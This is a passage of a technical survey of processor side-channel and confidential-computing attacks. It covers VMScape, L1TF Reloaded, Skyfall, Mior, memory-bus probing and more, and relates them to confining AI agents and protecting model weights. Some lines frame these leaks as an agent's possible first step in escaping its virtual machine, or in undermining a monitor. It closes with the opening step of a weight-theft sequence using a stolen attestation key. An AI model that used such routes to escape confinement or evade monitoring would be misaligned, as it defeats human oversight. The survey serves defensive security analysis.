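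VMScape targets the host program that serves the attacker's own virtual machine, so any guest on an affected system can attempt it, even if no other guest shares the hardware. What it can steal is limited because QEMU normally runs as a separate process for each virtual machine. The secrets at risk are mainly those the host holds on that guest's behalf, such as a disk key or a password for network storage. Developers who confine agents often keep credentials outside the virtual machine for safety, but VMScape could expose them if they are in the memory of the program that runs the virtual machine.

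An attacker can still use a QEMU process that holds no secrets of its own. The Linux documentation warns that an unprivileged program in a guest may be able to use the hypervisor to attack the guest's own kernel. Like QEMU, Amazon's Firecracker uses KVM and runs as an ordinary host program. The researchers demonstrated their attack on QEMU. Firecracker contains far less code for an attacker to exploit, but it depends on the same separation in the processor and probably needs the same fix.

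The Linux documentation lists AMD's Zen series, related chips from the Chinese company Hygon, and some Intel processors from the Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer generations as affected. Intel replied to *VMSCAPE* (2025) that its existing mitigations could deal with the problem and that its engineers were helping Linux apply them to programs such as QEMU.

Xen was not affected by the attack because of its design. Solar Designer (2025), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, quotes an explanation by Olivier Lambert, who had written about the attack. A Xen guest puts its requests in a queue, and the part of the system that imitates devices is much less likely to handle them on the same processor as the guest. That part also lacks unrestricted access to the host's memory. The ETH Zurich researchers said of VMware and Microsoft's Hyper-V only that they trusted AMD and Intel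 to have warned the makers.

The Linux fix clears the branch predictor after a guest runs and before QEMU runs again. The kernel skips this step if it can handle the guest's request without QEMU. With SMT enabled, a thread on the same core may still interfere, so full protection also requires the control that separates threads. Linux prints a warning if neither that control nor an equivalent is active. Linux does not apply the fix when it is running as a guest, on the reasoning that a hypervisor inside a virtual machine should already clear the predictor between its own guests.

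AMD's next processor generation, Zen 6, is not vulnerable to VMScape, according to a Linux patch described in 快科技's *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026), a Chinese technology report from December 4. Zen 6 adds a hardware feature that keeps the predictor's records for different contexts separate. Every Zen server already in use will still depend on the software fix.

### L1 Terminal Fault and the fixes of 2018

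To exploit L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), an attacker needed only the victim's data to be in the L1 cache, the small cache closest to the core. Unlike Spectre, L1TF did not require the victim to have a suitable piece of code. Researchers reported it to Intel in January 2018, and Intel made it public that August.

Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues explain the cause in *Rain*. When an Intel processor reaches an address-table entry marked invalid, it stops translating the address and reports a fault. Affected chips also looked in the L1 cache for data at the location given in the entry, and passed what they found to instructions they would later discard. A guest controls its own tables, so it could point such an entry at a physical location in the machine's memory. The processor then skipped the second translation, which normally keeps guests apart, so the guest could read anything in the L1 cache,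 whether it belonged to the host or to another customer.

Newer Intel chips fix the fault in hardware. On older ones, the only complete fix is to stop using the second set of tables, which cloud companies considered too expensive. They tried instead to keep sensitive data out of the cache in two ways. The hypervisor clears the L1 cache before it resumes a guest, either every time or only after it has run code that nobody has checked for this risk. SMT can also let two guests use the same core at once, so a rule called core scheduling allows this only if they trust each other.

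Core scheduling does not keep the hypervisor off the core. One of a guest's threads can be running while the hypervisor handles a request from the other. A strict version of the rule pauses the other thread whenever this happens, at a large cost in speed. Hertogh and colleagues set out what each combination leaves readable, apart from the attacker's own data:

| Who may share a core | Cache never cleared | Cache cleared after unchecked host code | Cache cleared before every return to a guest |
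|---|---|---|---|
| Any two guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests |
| Only guests that trust each other (core scheduling) | Host and other guests | Host | Host |
| The same, with the second thread paused while the hypervisor runs; or SMT off | Host and other guests | Data used by checked host code | Nothing |

Amazon and Google chose core scheduling with the lower-overhead form of cache clearing, which left the host's data readable. Linux developers doubted that the hypervisor's data was in the cache long enough for anyone to exploit it in practice. In *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (August 16, 2018), AWS told customers that every EC2 host had the new protections and that they did not need to act at the infrastructure level.

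### L1 Terminal Fault returns in public clouds

Hertogh and colleagues, most of them at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, tested in 2025 whether the remaining gap mattered. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, relied on a weakness in the hypervisor that developers had considered harmless. Programs routinely check that an index is within the bounds of a list before using it. A processor may read past the end of the list while guessing the outcome of that check. Researchers call such code a half-Spectre gadget because it lacks the second step that would transmit the data. However, the read brings the data into the L1 cache, where L1TF can read it.

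This meant that an attacker who could leak data from the host could also leak data from other customers. The victim did not have to share a core with the attacker, because the hypervisor could access the memory of every guest on the machine and the attacker could make it fetch that memory.

By 2019, engineers had already found such code in Xen and described how an attacker might combine it with L1TF, and one of them had demonstrated the attack on Linux after adding a suitable flaw. In 2020, Google tried to remove all such code that it could find in KVM. Hertogh and colleagues found a remaining instance, which was also present in the hypervisors that Google and Amazon were running.

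The researchers rented machines through ordinary customer accounts, with both companies' permission, and received no inside information about the software. To avoid exposing anyone else's data, they used servers that no other customer shared and attacked their own virtual machines. Both companies confirmed that their shared servers run the same hardware and software. The tests therefore show what happens once an attacker shares a server with a victim, but the attacker would first have to get onto that server, as Ristenpart and colleagues had done in 2009.

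On Google's older N1 machines, the researchers ran the attack 28 times against a virtual machine hosting a web server and recovered the server's complete private key 25 times. Successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, but the time varied widely because an early search of the host's memory could take half an hour or three days. Reading out the key took less than half an hour. An undisclosed Google defence slowed the attack but did not stop it, making about half of the bytes come out wrong, compared with about 5% on Amazon's machines and on standard Linux. When the researchers added virtual machines that kept the caches, disks and network as busy as they could, all ten attempts succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average, so the common argument that a noisy production server would drown out the signal did not hold here.

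On Amazon's C5 machines, the same flaw let the researchers read the host's memory and discover which virtual machines were present. They could not read those virtual machines' data, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps its guests' memory out of its own address space, so an attacker cannot make it fetch that memory. The two companies had similar processors and had applied the same specific fixes for L1TF, so this difference in design explains the different results.

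The host data that leaked on Amazon was not sensitive in itself, but Hertogh and colleagues argue that the leak weakens the system because an attacker with a separate software flaw could use the data to find a target in the host's memory. A leak of this kind could therefore be an agent's first step towards escaping its virtual machine through a conventional exploit.

AWS responded in Saidi's *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that its customers' guest data was not at risk and that they did not need to act. It repeated its advice to separate workloads by instance, enclave or function. That advice matters for anyone running several agents in containers inside one virtual machine, because Amazon's defence applies to the boundary around the virtual machine. Amazon had sponsored part of the research, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world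 threat to sensitive data* (2025). Google agreed that the attack threatened its customers directly and paid more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. Both companies installed a patch for the flaw in KVM, and Google also deployed a system that normally keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's address space on the affected processors.

Cloud companies do not publish what hardware is in their fleets, so the number of machines that were exposed is uncertain. Hertogh and colleagues estimated from public specifications that 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types, and 4 of Google's 20 Intel types, might use processors with the L1TF fault. A company can avoid the problem by running its agents on newer hardware, provided it knows which processor it is renting.

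### How an assurance about AMD's Zen 5 aged

Newer hardware may still leak data, as the Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA) on AMD processors show. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) describes them as side channels in which the timing of instructions, under particular conditions inside the chip, may reveal data from another context. Researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich found them while testing how well processors isolate contexts, according to The Hacker News' *AMD Warns of New Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025).

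AMD disclosed the attacks in July 2025 and released new microcode, which works only if the operating system and hypervisor are also updated. Two of the flaws, TSA-L1 and TSA-SQ, affected several generations of its EPYC server processors. AMD said its newest design, Zen 5, was not vulnerable to either, so a customer could reasonably have moved sensitive work to Turin, the server processors based on Zen 5.

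That statement was wrong. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) quotes the Xen Project's account of the correction, and AMD now says that Zen 5 is affected differently from earlier processors. A third flaw, which Xen calls TSA-Fill, may let an attacker infer data in the L1 cache. Microcode for Zen 5 reached the Linux firmware collection on September 23, 2026, and Google issued its bulletin for Turin machines in the week of November 12, sixteen months after the original disclosure.

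By then Google had blocked leaks between virtual machines and between a virtual machine and the host. But a program inside a virtual machine could still infer data from other programs on the same core, or from the guest's kernel, until the customer installed a patch and then stopped and started the machine. Restarting only the guest's operating system was not enough, because the patched kernel needs updated information about the processor before it can turn on its protection. Many customers could not yet install a patch, because Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the new flaw only in its development branch.

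Google rated the problem as medium severity, and AMD considers an attack complex to carry out. An agent alone in a virtual machine would gain little from the remaining leak, because it already controls most of what the leak exposes. The leak matters more if the same virtual machine also contains a program that holds passwords or monitors the agent. An AI company may rent a large virtual machine from Google and run its own hypervisor inside it, with one small virtual machine per agent. Google's fixes protect the boundary of the large virtual machine, but the company has to apply the updates itself to protect the boundaries of the small ones.

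The fixes for earlier processors have not settled the matter either. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines, exploits gaps in them.

### Branch Target Reuse and LoongLeak

Researchers disclosed two more processor leaks in the summer and autumn of 2026, only one of which is known to cross a virtual machine boundary.

In August, German researchers at the Helmholtz Center for Information Security disclosed LoongLeak, a flaw in processors from the Chinese company Loongson. The processors' caches leak data such as disk encryption keys and password hashes to other programs. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that an attacker can exploit the flaw from within a virtual machine and may be able to obtain the host's data. No software patch is feasible, so owners have to turn off the feature that runs two threads on a core or replace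 the processor. Loongson has fixed the flaw in its 3A6000 model. Few organisations outside China use these chips, but they may be common in China's public sector because the government has encouraged domestic hardware.

Branch Target Reuse, a variant of Spectre v2 from September, affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that it targets just-in-time compilers, which translate code into machine instructions while a program runs. Browsers, language runtimes and operating-system kernels all include such compilers. None of these is a hypervisor, so the attack is not evidence of a leak between virtual machines. It is more relevant to lighter sandboxes that run untrusted code within a language runtime.

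### Exploitation outside laboratories

When Hertogh and colleagues published their results, they knew of no earlier report of a realistic transient execution attack on a commercial cloud. Their own attack worked on production machines, but against victims they had set up themselves. On November 12, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used contained none of the three TSA flaws. Neither Google nor AMD reported any exploitation of those flaws.

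The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has used such attacks. Hertogh and colleagues spent several months developing and repeating their attack on Amazon's and Google's machines, and both companies said their monitoring never detected it, although Google had been watching for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. Conventional monitoring looks for crashes, forbidden accesses and suspicious commands, while these attacks consist of permitted operations whose effects stay inside the processor.

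Real attacks have probably been rare, since most intruders have easier options, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server. L1TF Reloaded took a team of specialists months to develop. An attacker who reuses published work has less work to do, but still needs to run code on the same physical machine as the victim, and that machine must be vulnerable and unpatched.

The researchers told CyberScoop that these flaws probably pose little threat to ordinary users. They thought the risk was greater for cloud providers, because they let strangers run code on shared hardware. A company that runs thousands of agents on shared servers faces much the same risk.

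## Leaks from confidential virtual machines to a hostile host

A hostile host can observe a guest far more closely than a neighbouring tenant can, because it schedules the guest, allocates its memory and can interrupt it at any moment. A confidential virtual machine stops the host from reading the guest's memory but leaves the host these powers, which it needs to run a cloud server. Castes and Baumann (2024), in *Sharing is leaking*, trace the repeated failures of confidential virtual machines to an arrangement in which programs that distrust each other take turns on one core and an untrusted hypervisor schedules them.

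### What interruptions reveal

The host can make a page of the guest's memory temporarily unavailable. When the guest next tries to use that page, the processor pauses the guest and notifies the host. The host learns which four-kilobyte page the guest tried to use and when, but doesn't see the data. A series of these page faults can show which part of a program is running.

Single-stepping is far more precise. The host sets a timer to interrupt the guest after each instruction, then checks the caches or the elapsed time before letting it continue. In the encryption routine that performs an extra addition for each 1 in a secret number, the total running time reveals only how many ones there are. A host that stops the routine after every instruction can see where each addition begins, so it can work out the order of the digits and recover the whole number. Stepping through constant-time code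 reveals much less.

Luca Wilke showed in a dissertation at the University of Lübeck that a host can single-step AMD SEV-SNP guests, and released software that makes it easy for other researchers to do the same. According to *Obelix* (2025), which proposes a way to disguise what a program is doing, nobody had proposed a countermeasure for AMD's technology by September 2025.

A host on AMD hardware has other ways to observe a guest. AMD restricts what the host can do to a guest's data in the cache, which should prevent attacks like Flush+Reload. In *Cohere+Reload*, Giner, Neela and Gruss regained precise cache measurements by exploiting how the processor keeps encrypted and decrypted copies of the same data consistent. Another group built side channels from the features that divide cache space and memory bandwidth between workloads. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places all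 of that group's techniques outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

The PowerHooK attack recovered bytes of an encryption key by using software to read the processor's power consumption. AMD replied that the attack was another way to exploit known weaknesses, and that SEV-SNP can be configured to prevent the host from taking these readings.

A hostile host can also use interrupts to change what a guest does. *HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) shows that a host can send malicious interrupts to SEV-SNP and TDX guests to get past the password checks of two standard Linux programs, OpenSSH and sudo. This is not a side channel, because the host interferes with the guest instead of observing it.

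### Comparing encrypted memory over time

Constant-time code gives little protection against a host that can read the guest's memory in encrypted form. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) explains that SEV-SNP mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses, but the same ciphertext each time the guest writes it to the same address.

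To avoid a branch that would reveal a secret bit, a program can always write to the same variable, storing a new value if the bit is 1 and the old value again if it is 0. The instructions and the address are the same in both cases, so the host can't distinguish them by measuring the cache or single-stepping the program. But the ciphertext changes only when the value changes, so a host that compares the ciphertext before and after the write learns the bit. In 2021 Mengyuan Li and colleagues used this kind of leak, called a ciphertext side channel, to recover private keys from constant-time code in the encryption library OpenSSL.

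The hypervisor can also move a guest's encrypted pages to other memory addresses, and the hardware re-encrypts the contents for each new address. Schlüter and colleagues used this to build a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker gets the system to encrypt known data and compares the results with the encrypted secret.

AMD addresses this with ciphertext hiding, an optional feature of its newer server processors. When the hypervisor reads a guest's private memory, the processor returns a constant value in place of the ciphertext, so the host cannot compare ciphertexts. Because the encryption stays the same, a device on the memory bus can still record the ciphertext. Intel built a similar restriction into TDX from the start, so a hypervisor that reads a guest's private memory gets zeros.

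### The record of SGX

Researchers developed many of these methods against SGX, Intel's older enclave technology. In 2015 Yuanzhong Xu, Weidong Cui and Marcus Peinado recovered whole text documents and the outlines of images from protected programs just by watching which memory pages the programs used. Single-stepping followed two years later and, as Wilke notes, led to many serious attacks.

The most damaging attack was probably Foreshadow, which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in August 2018. It was the original form of L1 Terminal Fault, the flaw that let a guest read anything in the L1 cache. The same flaw bypassed the check that protects enclaves, and the researchers used it to extract the keys that Intel's own enclave used to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary program pass for a genuine enclave and collect any secrets users send it.

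Intel's new microcode cleared the L1 cache whenever the processor left an enclave. It also gave patched machines new attestation keys, so a verifier could reject reports from unpatched ones. Because a second thread on the same core could still read the cache while an enclave ran, Intel made attestation reports show whether simultaneous multithreading (SMT) was on. Later processors fixed the fault in hardware.

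Intel also responded to single-stepping, but only years later, with a feature called AEX-Notify. It tells an enclave that an interrupt has occurred, so the enclave can make the next instruction harder to isolate. *Obelix* cautions that some older processors never received the feature and that outside researchers had not yet examined it thoroughly. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) likewise describes defences in general only as techniques that make attacks "more challenging to exploit".

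### Findings on Intel's TDX

Intel designed TDX to counter single-stepping. The TDX module, an Intel program that sits between the hypervisor and the guest, checks for signs of single-stepping. When it detects them, it lets the guest run a random number of further instructions after each interrupt, so the host should not know how many instructions the guest has run.

*TDXdown* shows how to defeat both parts of this defence. A host could distort the module's measurement of elapsed time, so that the module did not detect the single-stepping. The countermeasure also had a side channel of its own. Each time the module returned to the guest, it left a trace in the cache, and a host could count the guest's instructions by counting these traces. *TDXdown* describes this as weaker than single-stepping, but it was enough for a complete attack on the encryption library wolfSSL.

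Intel's researchers had independently found another way around the defence, according to the abstract of the talk *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX*. Version 1.5.06 of the module stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) then found new ones in *TDXploit*. They also found that an ordinary instruction for removing data from the cache still worked on guest memory, which let them make precise cache measurements anywhere in the guest.

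The researchers recovered a full AES key after observing 8,986 encryptions, and the secret behind a user's one-time login codes after observing a single run. The AES program they attacked looks up values in a table, a method long known to leak through caches, and most current software uses the processor's built-in AES instructions instead. The AES result is therefore better evidence of how well a host can measure than of how safe a typical encrypted disk is. The login-code result is more worrying because an attacker may get only one chance to observe a program using a secret.

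Ordinary applications have had far less scrutiny than encryption libraries. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TDXRay* that a host can still observe page faults and competition for the shared cache. They say that developers, including those who run AI models in TDX, lack practical tools for measuring how much their programs leak.

The TDX module, which runs some privileged instructions on a guest's behalf, is itself a target. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains how a malicious guest could make the module speculatively read past the end of a list while running these instructions, then infer the module's memory from the cache one bit at a time. The paper also describes a related attack by a malicious hypervisor. In its advisory on the flaw, Intel said only that information exposure was possible, which is a weaker finding than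 a demonstrated theft of keys.

Google and Intel spent five months in 2025 reviewing version 1.5 of the module, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*, and Intel patched five vulnerabilities that they found. One of the five, which Intel (2026) disclosed in February 2026, was a race condition in the module that might let a hypervisor gain privileges. Intel has disclosed more flaws since then:

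- In August 2026 Intel fixed a flaw in Xeon 6 processors that attackers could reach from System Management Mode, in which the machine's low-level firmware runs.
- In the same month Intel released microcode for another Xeon 6 flaw that might disclose information from systems using TDX.
- In November, as Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports, Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software.

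Most of these are ordinary bugs in software or access control, which patches can remove. They also make the number of named attacks a poor basis for ranking AMD and Intel. University groups have published several such attacks against SEV-SNP in the past two years, while many of Intel's problems have appeared in brief advisories with little detail for outsiders to assess.

### Skyfall and the state a failed start leaves behind

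Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall in the second week of November 2026. The attack lets a hostile hypervisor read data from an SEV-SNP guest, and it builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks that AMD disclosed sixteen months earlier.

The L1 cache can store a piece of data in any of several slots. To avoid checking all of them, an AMD processor predicts the right slot from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the prediction sometimes points to the wrong data. The processor soon detects the error and discards the work, but by then the wrong data may have affected the timing of other instructions.

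Earlier attacks exploited hash collisions only for virtual addresses, the kind that programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor computes the same hash for physical addresses and for addresses inside the chip. An attacker can therefore pick a virtual address that collides with one of these and sample data that no program has permission to read.

A guest's saved state is the most important data here. Whenever a guest stops running, the processor stores its register contents in protected memory, then reloads them when the guest resumes. The researchers found that a hypervisor can deliberately make resumption fail after the processor has brought part of the saved state into the cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the processor then skips its usual cleanup, so the hypervisor can read what remains.

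The team recovered a guest's register values and, from a test guest, the key to its encrypted disk. Skyfall can also read the guest's main memory, within tight limits. In separate experiments, the team obtained protected System Management Mode data and decrypted copies of AMD's microcode patches.

The researchers made the disk-key attack easier by changing the guest's kernel to pause at the right moment, because a key passes through the registers only briefly. A real attacker could not do this without changing the guest's measurement. The team says the attacker could instead single-step the guest until the key arrived. This is plausible, since SEV-SNP has no defence against single-stepping, but the disk-key experiment did not test it.

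Constant-time programming would not have protected the key, because Skyfall reads the value itself. This may be why AMD responded differently than it did to many other side channels, assigning the flaw an identifier, CVE-2026-40671, and preparing fixes. AMD lists microcode dated August 12, 2026, three months before the researchers published. It planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November, with fixes for embedded chips later. Customers get the firmware from their server maker, so when a particular cloud machine becomes safe also depends on the server maker and the cloud provider.

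For a model's owner, the theft of a disk key could be worse than the theft of any data the guest is processing. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic allows encrypted weights to be kept in ordinary cloud storage, where a hostile operator can copy them without touching the guest. An operator who then obtains the decryption key has the whole model.

### Mior and other attacks on start-up

A second team at ETH Zurich published Mior in the same week. Mior prevents the processor from setting up its protections, and the attacker then reads the guest's memory directly. It is not a side channel, but it leads to some of the same losses.

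When the machine starts, a separate security processor on the chip fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. *Mior* (2026) changed the routing inside the chip so that the security processor's reads and writes went to a graphics card controlled by the attacker instead of main memory. The security processor apparently reads the values back to check them, and the card returned the expected values. The machine started normally, but part of the real table was never filled in, including the entry that protects the table itself.

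The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections. The team switched on debugging for a guest whose owner had forbidden it, then used the security processor's debugging commands to read and change the guest's memory. The Hacker News reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team copied a harmless guest's measurement into a malicious guest, so the malicious guest's attestation reports described the harmless software. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding on.

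This reliability depends on stronger preconditions. Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor. Mior also requires control of the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) and a suitable device in the server. The researchers modified the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked. They argue that this is fair because AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS under SEV-SNP. They tested one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. AMD lists new security firmware for Mior, also dated August 12, and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December.

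Mior is the latest in a series. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) identified a circular problem in the design. Entries in the ownership table protect the rest of the table, so something else has to protect it until those entries exist. A gap in that temporary protection let the host corrupt the table. According to the paper, this defeated every guarantee of SEV-SNP on all three processor generations that support it.

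*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) then misled the security processor by redirecting traffic inside the chip, which let the researchers read and write guest memory and forge attestation reports. AMD rated this flaw 5.9 out of 10 and described it as a threat to the guest's integrity, although the researchers could also read the guest's data. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) used another routing trick to make the security processor write values the researchers chose. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* summarises another report to the company, in which researchers made the same processor read outdated data.

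Mior does not rely on the flaw behind Fabricked, so AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop it. So many separate routes to one component suggest that AMD has patched individual flaws but not the underlying weakness, which is that the host can configure the connections the security processor depends on.

### Which attackers qualify

All the attacks on AMD's chips in this section require the attacker to control the host, and some require more. An ordinary customer who rents a neighbouring virtual machine therefore cannot carry them out.

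| Attacker | Control over the server | Published attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer | Its own guest | None of those on SEV-SNP above; on TDX, the leak from the module, if unpatched |
| An administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the host | The hypervisor | Page tracking, single-stepping, cache measurements, ciphertext comparison (unless the processor hides it), Skyfall |
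| The cloud operator, or someone else who can replace firmware | The hypervisor, the BIOS and attached devices | All of these, and Mior |

These preconditions are some reassurance to a weight owner who uses a TEE mainly to protect against outside hackers. If the owner distrusts the cloud company, or a government that could compel it, the adversary meets every precondition from the start. That adversary can also try repeatedly on a machine with no other customers, and the guest is unlikely to notice.

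### Telling patched machines from unpatched ones

For many known flaws, attestation can distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. A report from an AMD processor includes version numbers for its security firmware and microcode, and AMD publishes the lowest version that includes each fix. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives a minimum firmware value of 5 on the EPYC 9005 series. For the older 7003 series, it lists a minimum value and a separate bit that marks the fix. A model's owner can add these minimums to the key service's rules so that the service withholds the decryption key from outdated machines.

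This check should work even against Mior's forged reports. Mior changed the measurement of the guest's software, but AMD derives the signing key partly from the version numbers, so old firmware should not be able to sign as new firmware. The check would fail if an attacker had obtained the newer signing key, which some attacks on the memory bus have made possible.

Owners have to look up the attestation values for each fix. The table of fixes for May in AMD (2026) gives no value for the EPYC 4004 series. For Skyfall and Mior, an owner needs the values for the August microcode and security firmware, and also needs to know whether the platform firmware adds protection that those values do not reflect.

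Settings matter as well as versions. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) showed in *StackWarp* that a host could corrupt a guest's stack pointer, which tracks where a running program keeps its temporary data, and concluded that leaving SMT on undermined SEV-SNP's integrity guarantee. AMD released microcode for this in July 2025, and its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the microcode values that a verifier should require. AMD's attestation reports also show whether SMT and ciphertext hiding are on, so an owner can require SMT to be off and ciphertext hiding to be on. For TDX, Intel publishes lists that a verifier can check a machine's versions against.

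Checking version numbers cannot detect a flaw that the manufacturer has yet to fix. Etiido Uko of Tom's Hardware reports that the ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. AMD released the server firmware between November 26 and December 15, and published its advisory in April 2026. Until late November, a fully updated machine was vulnerable and would have passed every check. An owner had no public reason to require the new version until April. Raising the minimum version afterwards protects only later releases of the key. If a hostile host had already used the flaw to copy the weights, it would still have them after the patch and a change of key.

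## Memory bus probing and forged attestation

An attacker with physical access to a server can attach equipment to the memory bus between the processor and the memory chips. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three such attacks: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge attestation reports to deceive a model's owner without touching any of the owner's machines.

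### Why the same value always encrypts the same way

On Intel's server processors, writing a value twice to the same address under the same key produces the same ciphertext. The same property exposes SEV-SNP guests to ciphertext comparison. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protections, calls this a codebook. Someone who watches the bus for long enough can build a dictionary for each address and look up later values in it.

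The dictionary reveals more when the data is more predictable. Intel encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. A block that holds only a yes or a no has two possible ciphertexts. A block of model weights in a common 16-bit format holds eight weights and has far too many possible values to list, so reading weights directly off the bus this way is unlikely to work. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because programs that use them often copy values from a small, predictable set.

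Intel suggests that programmers mix random data into predictable blocks. Random data that is added once and never changed only makes the dictionary larger. Stopping an observer on the bus requires new random data with every write, which takes extra storage.

Intel's original SGX, built for PCs, did not have this weakness. Its encryption also used a counter that changed with every write, so the same value produced different ciphertext each time. The processor checked the counters using a tree of records, with the top level stored on the chip. This let it detect altered data (integrity) and old copies put back in memory (freshness).

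The tree was slow because reading protected memory also meant fetching several levels of the tree. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains why Intel dropped it for servers. Each additional level multiplied the amount of protected memory by eight but added traffic. According to Georgia Tech, Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of encrypted memory to a terabyte, which would have taken four more levels. Without the tree, only a small delay for encryption remained.

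Intel first published that paper in March 2021, more than four years before the attacks. It states that the server design does not protect integrity or freshness against hardware attacks, and that the design keeps data confidential only from someone who sees the ciphertext once. The tradeoff made commercial sense because few AI workloads would fit in 512 megabytes. Some newer Intel systems can store a short integrity code with each 64 bytes of memory, but Intel lists no protection against replayed data in that mode either.

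Fixing this will take new hardware. Intel told the Georgia Tech team that microcode cannot change the encryption engine in current processors.

### Watching the bus and tampering with it

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer only lets the attacker record the signals, while an active one changes them.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that an attacker could work out which memory an enclave was using, because addresses cross the bus unencrypted. Georgia Tech, citing that work, puts the equipment cost at around $170,000. At that price, a cloud customer could reasonably have assumed that only governments and well-funded laboratories could afford bus probing.

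WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, brought the cost of probing the memory bus below $1,000. It targeted SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team built a passive interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted the machine's attestation key.

TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory, and so to Intel's TDX and to AMD's SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors. The equipment again cost under $1,000, although the attack also requires expertise. Georgia Tech says a hobbyist could build the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and the team recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser not designed for the job.

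The cheap equipment could record only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs as many as 16 to turn on SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore modified the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on the recorded channel. They also forced data out of the processor's caches and controlled when the enclave ran, so TEE.fail requires control of the host's software as well as its hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack that takes three minutes once those conditions are met.

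The team attacked a program that signs messages. For each signature, the program picks a secret one-time number and processes it a few digits at a time. At each step, the digits determine which entry the program copies from a table of precomputed values. The researchers matched each encrypted copy to an entry in the encrypted table and so learned the digits without decrypting anything. Anyone who knows the one-time number can calculate the permanent signing key from the finished signature, so the researchers needed to observe only one signature to get the key.

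On AMD's Zen 5 the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code, even though these processors support ciphertext hiding.

Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampers with the memory bus. It uses an interposer that, according to KU Leuven, costs less than 50 euros. The interposer alters the signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the access rules allow.

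Intel had anticipated this kind of trick and, after removing the tree, relied partly on trusted firmware to check for such duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Intel and AMD also released software fixes after the KU Leuven team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. The new interposer gets past start-up checks because it can behave normally while they run and redirect addresses later.

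| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (passive) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The server's memory slots and control over the enclave's execution | The machine's attestation key |
| Battering RAM (active) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | The server's motherboard | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (passive) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | The server's memory slots and the host's kernel | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD guest |

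Passive and active attacks need different remedies. An integrity check can detect tampering, but not an observer who only reads the memory bus. Stopping that observer requires encryption that produces different ciphertext each time the same data is written. Intel's optional integrity code therefore makes active attacks like Battering RAM harder but does not remove the deterministic encryption that TEE.fail exploits.

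### From a stolen attestation key to a model's weights

Each Intel server has a key that certifies its other attestation keys. Both SGX and TDX depend on it, and an enclave supplied by Intel uses it in ordinary encrypted memory. TEE.fail recovered this key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date.

Suppose a model's owner uses the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in which a key service releases the weights' decryption key to any TEE with a valid report. The theft would then go as follows:

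1. The attacker extracts the attestation key from a server of their own.
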